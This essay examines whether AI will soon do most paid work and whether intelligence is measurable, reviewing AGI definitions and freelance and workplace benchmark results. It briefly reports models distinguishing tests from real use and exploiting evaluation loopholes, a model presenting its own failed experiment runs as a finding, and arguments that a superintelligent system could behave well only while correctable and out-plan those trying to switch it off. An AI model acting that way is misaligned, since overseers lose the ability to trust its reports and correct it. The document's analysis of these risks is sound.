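# Two disputes behind the AI risk debate: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and whether intelligence can be measured

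## The two questions and their place in the debate on AI risk

The debate on AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could do very large-scale harm, even causing people to permanently lose control of their future. Much of the debate stems from two questions that are not themselves about harm. The work question, which is empirical, is whether AI systems will soon do most of the work that people do for pay. The measurement question, which is conceptual, is whether intelligence is a quantity that one system can have more of than another and can keep gaining.

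A yes to either question is the first premise of an argument for serious concern about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, lists both large-scale unemployment and the loss of human control over AI among the worst possible outcomes. Its contributors also reported that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected severe danger to public safety within a few years.

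### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and let it write out intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains come increasingly from these later techniques, though larger initial training runs still help. People sometimes dismiss the technology as "next-token prediction" (a token is a word or part of one), which is accurate but explains little. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker compared this description to the equally true remark that a brain consists of cells, and asked in what sense such systems are intelligent.

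An agent is a language model with tools and a task. The model reads the task, chooses an action (such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web), reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way. An agent can attempt a job itself instead of only helping a person by answering questions, so whether AI will soon do most economically useful work is a much less hypothetical question than it was when chatbots were the state of the art.

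Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Remote Labor Index measures performance on paid work directly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects worth a total of $144,000. One project asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic bathroom images based on a scanned land-registry plan, site photographs and measurements. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's files with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best rate was 2.5% at launch and 16.1% eight months later, the latter from Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

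That number is small, but the speed at which it is rising can look alarming. A test at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, can also be read both ways. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected any of these results or sent it back for revision if a human colleague had handed it in. However, Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the successors of both models and found that they too fell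 short of the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues also explain why AI can score high on a benchmark without having much effect on the economy. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. The evidence on the work question is mixed, but it is changing fast enough that informed people now consider very short timescales possible. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter, the blogger Zvi wrote that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

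### From lost work to lost leverage

The argument for AI risk that starts from the claim that AI will soon do most economically useful work does not require AI to have hostile intentions, or even to be especially intelligent.

1. AI systems come to do most paid work, better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Firms and states that keep people in those roles fall behind rivals that do not, so the change spreads even where few people want it.
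3. People then earn little from work. They have less to spend, their strikes threaten nobody, and governments live on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes on wages.
4. Economies and states have served people tolerably well in large part because they needed people's labour and cooperation.
5. Institutions therefore lose a main reason to serve people, just as people lose the means to make them do so.

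Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version. They contrast it with the more familiar stories of a sudden AI takeover, and they add culture as another system that could drift away from human interests. To support step 4, they first note that US consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output and that payment for labour has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. People mostly have money to spend because they can do useful work, and this is why the economy supplies them with goods such as coffee. Voting and consumer choice are visible ways for people to steer such systems. The systems' dependence on human labour also lets people steer them, but Kulveit and colleagues remark that this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen the systems work without it.

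If no society has ever done without most human labour, then no society has tested step 4 either, so the claim rests on reasoning about incentives. Somebody could accept steps 1 to 3 and still hold that votes, share ownership and welfare payments would protect people well enough. Kulveit and colleagues partly grant this. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, and lose only their say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs, for instance because AI firms outbid them for land and energy. A reader who cares mainly about living standards will find relative disempowerment much less frightening than Kulveit and colleagues do.

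The argument does not depend on AI systems disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough, since the pressure comes from competition between the people who use the systems. The point was still under discussion at the end of 2026. In *AI #197*, Zvi expects very strong forces to push towards handing decisions over to AI even if the AI is on our side. Other researchers doubt this gradual scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, though it credits them with bringing economic, political, cultural and military risks into one framework.

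### From greater intelligence to lost control

The argument that starts from intelligence has a different shape.

1. Intelligence is a quantity, and a system with more of it is better at reaching its goals in nearly every domain.
2. AI systems keep gaining intelligence, and nothing stops them at the human level.
3. A system far above that level can out-plan the people who try to supervise, correct or switch it off.
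4. High intelligence does not guarantee goals that people would approve of.
5. People therefore could not control such a system, and could not count on it to want what they want.

In this debate, loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses the term this way in its summary of the 2026 safety report. Some versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which makes the rise in step 2 very fast.

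Step 4 goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The main reply, set out in the Cosmos Institute essay *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, is that a model that learns from human writing has to represent what people praise and condemn, so it absorbs some human values along with its abilities. Supporters of the argument answer that good behaviour is weak evidence that a model has those values, because a capable system with other goals would have good reason to behave well while people could still correct it.

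Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the disagreement about AI to the question of whether intelligence can be measured. Those they call intelligence realists take intelligence to be a single universal capacity, measurable across all systems. Intelligence pluralists take it to be many capacities, each tied to a context, which no single scale can rank. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works on open sand but would fail in a forest. Pluralists hold that there is no further fact about whether the ant navigates better or worse than an animal that steers by landmarks. Realists reply that both animals solve the same abstract problem under different conditions.

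Which of these views people hold affects what they fear. If intelligence is a single scale and machines are moving up it, at some point they will pass us on everything at once. Oldenburg and colleagues connect this picture with the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Pluralists expect many separate harms from many separate systems, and the paper's examples are biased decisions in criminal justice, misinformation and the displacement of labour. Someone can therefore reject the first step of the control argument and still worry about AI's effect on work. Oldenburg and colleagues present the two views as ends of a spectrum, with many researchers in between who take both kinds of risk seriously.

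The control argument may not need a scale of intelligence at all. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is worrying even without a theory of intelligence. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the same group judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make loss of control real, but that the time they could act alone was growing rapidly. That judgement predates the Fable and Astra models that Epoch tested.

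### How a definition of AGI ties the questions together

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, but its exact definition is part of the dispute. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, a company that is trying to build AGI. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

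This wording is attractive because it spares OpenAI from having to define intelligence. One can check, at least in principle, whether machines outperform people at most paid work without waiting for psychologists and philosophers to agree on a definition. In effect, the Charter uses the work question where one would expect the measurement question.

The substitution did not last long. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the new definition and in the next sentence explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which makes sense only if there is such a thing as being generally smarter. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) stated the company's mission in terms of AGI without giving either definition,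 and warned against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The existence of an "intelligence index" does not settle whether intelligence can be measured, because the results of any set of tests can be combined into a single number, whether or not a single capacity lies behind them.

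### Why neither answer settles the other

AI could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other, so the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that companies build thousands of specialised systems, each excellent at one trade and useless at the rest. Together these could do most paid work, even if no common scale of intelligence ranked them. Or suppose that intelligence is as measurable as mass and that machines have more of it than any person. People could still do most paid work, because it needs hands or a legal licence, because customers want a human being, or because the machines cost too much to run. It is also consistent to answer yes to both questions, or no to both. Unlike the measurement question, the work question depends on timing, so a person can deny that AI will do most work soon and still expect it by 2070.

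Although the two questions are logically independent, evidence on one can bear on the other. If a single capacity underlies performance on very different tasks, progress on benchmarks should carry over to jobs that nobody has tested; otherwise, each occupation has to be checked separately. People's opinions are probably less independent than the questions themselves. Cosmos Institute, whose survey of disputes includes the replacement of workers, observes that any of the positions could in principle be combined, but that the same temperaments tend to produce the same sets of answers. This is a plausible impression, but the institute gives no polling figures to support it.

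### Who takes part

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the systems and publish much of the evidence about them. Academic AI researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, work on both capabilities and dangers. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Anton Korinek mostly study the work question. Philosophers and psychologists focus more on the measurement question, and psychologists were arguing about human intelligence tests long before language models existed. Forecasters, such as those at the Forecasting Research Institute, collect predictions with dates and the reasons behind them. Critics of the whole framing, such as the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, come from most of these fields. Acemoglu, Hinton, Russell and Narayanan served as senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, which carries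 a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

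## What counts as most economically useful work

Two people can agree about everything that AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether AI will then do most economically useful work. They may disagree about whether to count tasks or jobs, and whether to include work like roofing and childcare or only work done at a computer. They may also disagree about whether "do" means being able to do the work or actually doing it, since machines that could replace workers often don't.

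### The main definitions

The idea of judging machines by the work they can do is older than today's AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI from the field of international security. The definition requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reprints the passage with Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes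 computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, but argued that human-level AI could hardly mean anything else, since humans do all of those jobs.

The same article also contains a weaker claim, that with human-level AI, machines could take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, 2012). Doing most tasks is a very different requirement from doing all jobs, and later definitions differ on which of the two they use.

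The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires better performance than Nilsson's test, since machines have to outperform humans, but across less work, since "most" economically valuable work is enough. The Charter does not specify which humans the systems have to outperform, how much the systems may cost, or how to measure "most".

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, defines two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording comes from the group's first survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Full automation of labour is the point when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply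 than human workers. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The baseline is human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. But a footnote in the same article defines the milestone as outperforming the top human on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no cost limit.

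| Definition | How much work | Quality | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | The jobs people ordinarily do, scored as a fraction | Acceptable | No condition | Included |
| OpenAI's Charter | "Most" | Better than humans | No condition | Not excluded |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Not excluded |
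| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human labour | Excluded |

Many other wordings are in use. An older questionnaire by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked about machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. FutureSearch, which compares the forecasts of several AI researchers, uses "most purely cognitive labor" and admits that this definition fits some of them only loosely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard instead of work.

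### Four ways to measure "most"

If every job in an economy consisted of ten equally long tasks, and AI could do eight of the ten in each job, it could do 80% of all tasks. But it couldn't do any whole job, because each would still include two tasks that only a person could do.

If AI can instead do all ten tasks in eight of the occupations and none in the other two, it can still do 80% of the tasks, but it can now also do 80% of the jobs in full. The share of tasks alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people AI could replace outright.

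Real tasks also take different amounts of time. In the earlier example, AI can do eight of the ten tasks in every occupation. If each of those eight takes three hours a week and the other two take eight hours each, AI can do 24 of the week's 40 hours of work, or 60%.

Finally, let pay differ. Suppose that an employer who hired people separately for each task would pay $20 an hour for the eight tasks that AI can do and $45 an hour for the other two. A worker's weekly pay is then $480 plus $720, which is $1,200. AI can do the $480 part, or 40% of the wage bill. (It matters that pay differs between tasks within a job. If lawyers simply earned three times as much as cleaners for every hour, and AI could do the same part of both jobs, the wage-bill share would equal the share of hours.)

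| What AI can do | Tasks | Hours | Wage bill | Whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal tasks in every occupation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| All ten tasks in eight occupations | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Eight shorter tasks in every occupation | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Eight shorter, worse-paid tasks in every occupation | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the bottom row, AI can do most work if we count tasks or hours, less than half if we count wages, and none if we count whole jobs. So people could agree on what AI can do in this economy and still disagree about whether it can do most of the work.

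One weakness of counting tasks is that the result depends on how the list divides up a job. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist, whose job has 27 tasks in the US occupational database O*NET. AI may read mammograms better than the radiologist does, but it is not very good at the other 26 tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. Reading mammograms is under 4% of the tasks on that list, but it would be a larger percentage if the list combined some of the others.

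Counting hours avoids this problem, but it isn't always clear what automating part of an activity means. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an expert panel that expected 47% of the time spent washing dishes to be automated within ten years, and reasonably asks what that would mean. A machine might do the washing while a person still clears the table and loads the machine, but the panel's members may have imagined different things.

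The wage bill is probably closest to what "economically valuable" suggests, but employers mostly pay for jobs, not tasks, so somebody has to estimate what each task is worth. Counting whole jobs avoids this estimate but can miss a large change. If AI does eight of each worker's ten equal tasks, an employer could give the remaining work of five people to one of them. The other four would lose their jobs unless the firm found more for them to do, even though no job was fully automatable.

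A survey by Anthropic shows how easily these measures can be confused. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now. Every worker in the imaginary economy with equal tasks could truthfully give that answer and still have a full day's work each week that AI can't do. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold leaves a similar gap, since a system could meet it in every office job without being able to do any of those jobs from start to finish.

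### Farming and other hard cases

Around 1800 most American workers worked on farms. Very few do now. If "most economically useful work" means the work people did in 1800, machines were doing most of it long before anybody built a language model, and people found other work. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

The mechanization of farming is a good reason to doubt that automating most existing work must leave most people idle, but it is a weaker precedent for AI as defined above. A tractor needs a driver, so it is neither "highly autonomous" in the Charter's sense nor "unaided" in AI Impacts' sense. Farm machinery also couldn't do the office and hospital jobs that farm workers' descendants found, whereas a system that met the Charter's definition might be able to do much of the new work.

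The example also shows that the claim needs a base year. If we count only the work people do for pay today, and update the list every year, machines will never do most of it, because work drops off the list when people stop doing it. Nilsson ran into this problem. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, he first required programs to perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform. He then settled for the capability to automate them, since many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. The Forecasting Research Institute uses human performance in 2025 as its standard, but its wording doesn't make clear whether occupations invented later count.

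Prices cause a related problem, because work usually gets cheaper when a machine does it. Suppose that the only paid work in a country is translation, worth $60 billion a year, and nursing, worth $40 billion. AI takes over all translation, and the price of translation falls by 95%, so the same translations are now worth $3 billion. At the old prices AI does 60% of the country's work, but at the new prices it does $3 billion out of $43 billion, or about 7%. When work is measured at current prices, AI's share shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

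Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every task of the time, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and making clay pots. The Greeks would have had more leisure, but their living standards would still have been far below ours, because even an unlimited supply of free pots has limited value. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, so automating all existing work is a smaller achievement than it sounds. This argument doesn't rule out concerns about how income would be distributed.

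Unpaid care is hard to classify for a different reason. Home health aides, who are on Nilsson's list, are paid for work that many people do for their parents for free. Measuring work by wages leaves out the unpaid care, although measuring it by hours could include both. Nilsson's phrase "for pay" also excludes unpaid care, but the Charter's "economically valuable" might include it, since families would have to pay someone to do the work if the relative stopped.

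Whether to include physical work changes the claim more than any other choice of scope. Nilsson deliberately included cleaners and farm workers, and Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about truck drivers and surgeons. The Forecasting Research Institute and FutureSearch leave out physical work, so AI could meet their definitions of AGI while people still wired every house and washed every hospital patient. The restriction is sensible for studying language models, but "AI will do most work" is a misleading summary of the narrower claim.

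There are also jobs in which people want a human being. AI Impacts' exemption for jury members seems harmless, because hardly anyone is a juror for a living. Marriage counsellors, tour guides, priests, and waiters whose customers like to talk to them are harder to classify. If a preference for humans counts as an intrinsic advantage, the test excludes much of the service sector. Machines could then pass it more easily, but the result would be less relevant to whether people have jobs.

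### "Can do", "can do more cheaply" and "does"

Suppose a person charges $40 for a piece of work and an AI system can do it equally well for $160. The AI *can do* the work within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour, but a firm wouldn't save money by switching. If the AI's price falls to $30, it *can do* the work *more cheaply*, as AI Impacts requires. Whether it *does* the work also depends on things such as whether the law allows it and whether the firm reorganises around it.

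"Can" also has a looser and a stricter sense. When Grace and colleagues asked about individual tasks, such as folding laundry, they called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if nobody had built one yet. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only systems that customers can buy.

Machines don't always get the work they can do more cheaply than people. An article from Foresight Institute cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Under this law, two parties can usually gain from trade even if one is better at everything. If machines are scarce, it makes economic sense to use them where their advantage over people is greatest and leave other work to people. But the law doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The article also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who describes machines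 doing almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage and so gaining almost all income.

This distinction matters for the debate on risk because the argument about lost leverage begins with AI systems that actually do most paid work, whereas all the definitions in the table concern what AI *could* do. A forecast that AI will meet one of these definitions supports the argument only when combined with a claim that AI will be widely adopted. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) separates the question of what AI becomes capable of from the question of what then happens in the economy. The argument about lost control depends less on adoption, since a system could be dangerous because of what it can do, even if few firms use it.

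### The easiest and hardest definitions to meet

On a generous reading, the Charter's definition is the easiest in the table to meet. If we count tasks, ignore cost, and let thousands of specialised systems share the work, AI only needs to outperform people at 51 of the 100 tasks in the imaginary economy. The definition is much harder to meet if it refers to whole jobs, and AI that can do eight tasks in every occupation falls far short of it. People who say AGI is near and people who say it is far off can therefore both quote the Charter accurately.

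The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is harder to meet than the Charter's in that it requires better than 90th-percentile work in every office occupation, but easier in that it doesn't require robots. Software alone could meet it and still fall short of the Charter's definition if most valuable work turned out to be physical.

In principle, high-level machine intelligence is the hardest to reach, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers surveyed apparently disagreed, since they gave it even odds by 2047 but gave full automation of labour even odds only by 2116. In a later round, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), there was still a gap of 56 years between the two.

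Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or thought about adoption despite being told not to. Respondents also had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon, before giving a date for all of them, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. They may also think that AI could do every task in a job and still not be able to do the job, for instance because somebody has to decide which task comes next and answer for the result.

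## How AI systems perform on real paid work

Testing AI on one task at a time can't tell us whether it could do a job in which somebody has to decide which task comes next and answer for the result. Several organisations have therefore given AI agents whole pieces of work that a client or employer would normally pay a person to do. Their results differ widely. In November 2026 the best model completed about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard, while no model met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

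### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* from work that freelancers had already finished. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and advertised in the 43 that seemed suitable. Freelancers sold them samples of earlier work for $41 on average. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240, from 23 categories. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished product. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the averages.

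An agent gets only the brief and the files, and its work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as what they commissioned. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, and agreement between evaluators is 94.4%. This figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because in a round where 97.5% of the work fails, two evaluators who each rejected that share of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

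Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a checklist for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still be unprofessional, especially in design. They then had evaluators judge the work as a whole. They also had evaluators compare two agents' versions of the same project, and used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings can show that agents are improving even when nearly all of their work is still unacceptable.

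The test leaves out work that requires physical presence (such as local photography), contact with the client (such as tutoring), or a long wait to see whether it succeeded (such as getting a website to rank higher in search results). It also leaves out back-end programming (writing code that runs on a company's servers), because the evaluators' web platform can't easily display it. These exclusions don't all favour AI. Including more programming might well raise models' scores, because it is one of the things they do best.

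### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the first round, Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, completed only one more project than each of the next two models, so the ranking meant little. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reported that the agents earned $1,810 of a possible $143,991. They earned about 1.3% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so the projects they completed paid less than average.

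The 16.1% that news outlets reported for July was provisional. The Decoder explained that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both organisations behind the test now report 15.8%.

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on that day's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Fable 5.2, with 41.3%, finished almost twice as many projects as any other model and more than twice as many as its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (17.9%). The size of the latest jump therefore depends entirely on one model. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so chance can't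 explain the lead.

The agents' software also changed between rounds. In October 2025, agents had up to $30 per project and worked through either text commands or a simulated desktop. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models ran in the commercial programming agents Claude Code and Codex, on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs. Each project had a limit of 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The Center also added a second agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing to correct or the budget runs out.

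The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better software. The Center writes that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much. An employer may not care how much each contributed, since both are for sale. The split matters more to anyone extrapolating the trend, because the gain from removing an obvious handicap, such as a small budget, can't be repeated indefinitely.

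Even acceptable work isn't necessarily cheap. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every attempt, each successful project would have cost about $950, counting failed attempts, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower because the Center set the budget so that most attempts would finish within it. But a client would also have had to pay someone to check which results were usable.

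### What goes wrong

Scale Labs sorted the early failures by type. In 45.6% of the failed projects the work was of poor quality, sometimes at the level of a child's drawing. In 35.7% it was incomplete, for instance because a video broke off early. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changes shape between two views. The figures add up to more than 100% because a project can fail in several ways. The successes were mostly in creating sound effects, logos and advertisements, separating a voice from music, writing reports and looking up data.

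By July the errors were less crude. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still too simple for professional work. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was bare and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

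The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take freelancers longer. The Center therefore doesn't summarise its results as a time horizon, the measure METR uses for software tasks. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person yet beyond current models, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

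### Why AI does better on GDPval

Models did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, which tests them on work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Industry experts grade the results. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models came close to matching humans on it, at a time when the best agent on their own test completed six of 240 projects. They take GDPval as evidence that AI can help people with their work, but not that it can do whole projects alone.

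One of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording. An agent that could research the company's services and summarize them well would pass a test of writing and web search. For this project, it also has to draw the scenes, animate them, match them to the recording and deliver a video file that plays. The agent gets no credit for the summary if the animation looks amateurish.

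If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. At 92% per part, it would complete 43% of projects, so a modest improvement on each part can quadruple the number of finished projects. Real projects don't follow this model exactly, as the finding about longer projects shows, but it explains how a system can do most parts of a job well and still rarely complete the whole job.

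More recent GDPval results are harder to interpret. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did. Because the test is internal, this is OpenAI's claim about its own product. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, publishes results on a version called GDPval-AA v2. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 Elo points on that version, over 100 more than Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. This shows which model is better, but not whether either is as good as a human expert.

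Pass rates also depend on who does the grading. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge the freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the agent still ranked the models almost correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people had passed 6.25%. According to the Center, judging such work requires operating professional software, which agents do worst, so an AI judge can miss a fake like the bathroom picture. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

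### Partial credit and finished work at Epoch

Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks grew out of an experiment by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, who tried to automate his own job. Epoch proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, as a way around the limitations of ordinary benchmarks. The AI failed all of Ho's tasks, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

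The best two models scored 65% in the larger test of October 2026, but as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may have satisfied the easier items on the checklist. For instance, they could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could carry out. The score therefore doesn't mean that Epoch is 65% of the way to automating the tasks.

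One of the mistakes shows why the missing third matters. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models and limit how many tokens each could use. It set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Somebody marking the work with a checklist could give it credit for running an experiment, collecting data and writing up a result. But the result was wrong, and a colleague who trusted it would have been worse off than with no experiment.

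Fable 5.1 failed more visibly at designing a graphic in Epoch's style. It had plenty of examples to learn from, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, and it now partly automates that task in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out a task on which AI did particularly well. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

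A week after Fable 5.2 topped the Remote Labor Index, it was one of six models that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's follow-up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the follow-up to 17 November 2026. The two results are compatible. An agent that makes an acceptable graphic four times out of ten would score 40% under the Remote Labor Index's scoring method, but Epoch still couldn't hand graphics over to it, because somebody would have to check each one and redo most of them. Epoch's tasks also require the model to find the information it needs, whereas the freelance projects come with a complete brief.

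Other tests show the same gap between partial and complete success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects that last several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones got the obvious things right but missed details that required combining several sources. The stronger models' errors are harder to notice, so people reviewing their work may have fewer mistakes to correct but more trouble finding them.

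All-or-nothing scoring can be too strict, since clients and employers often accept imperfect work. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, uses a more practical rule. A single serious factual error, such as an invented court citation, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero, which is close to how a law firm would view such an error.

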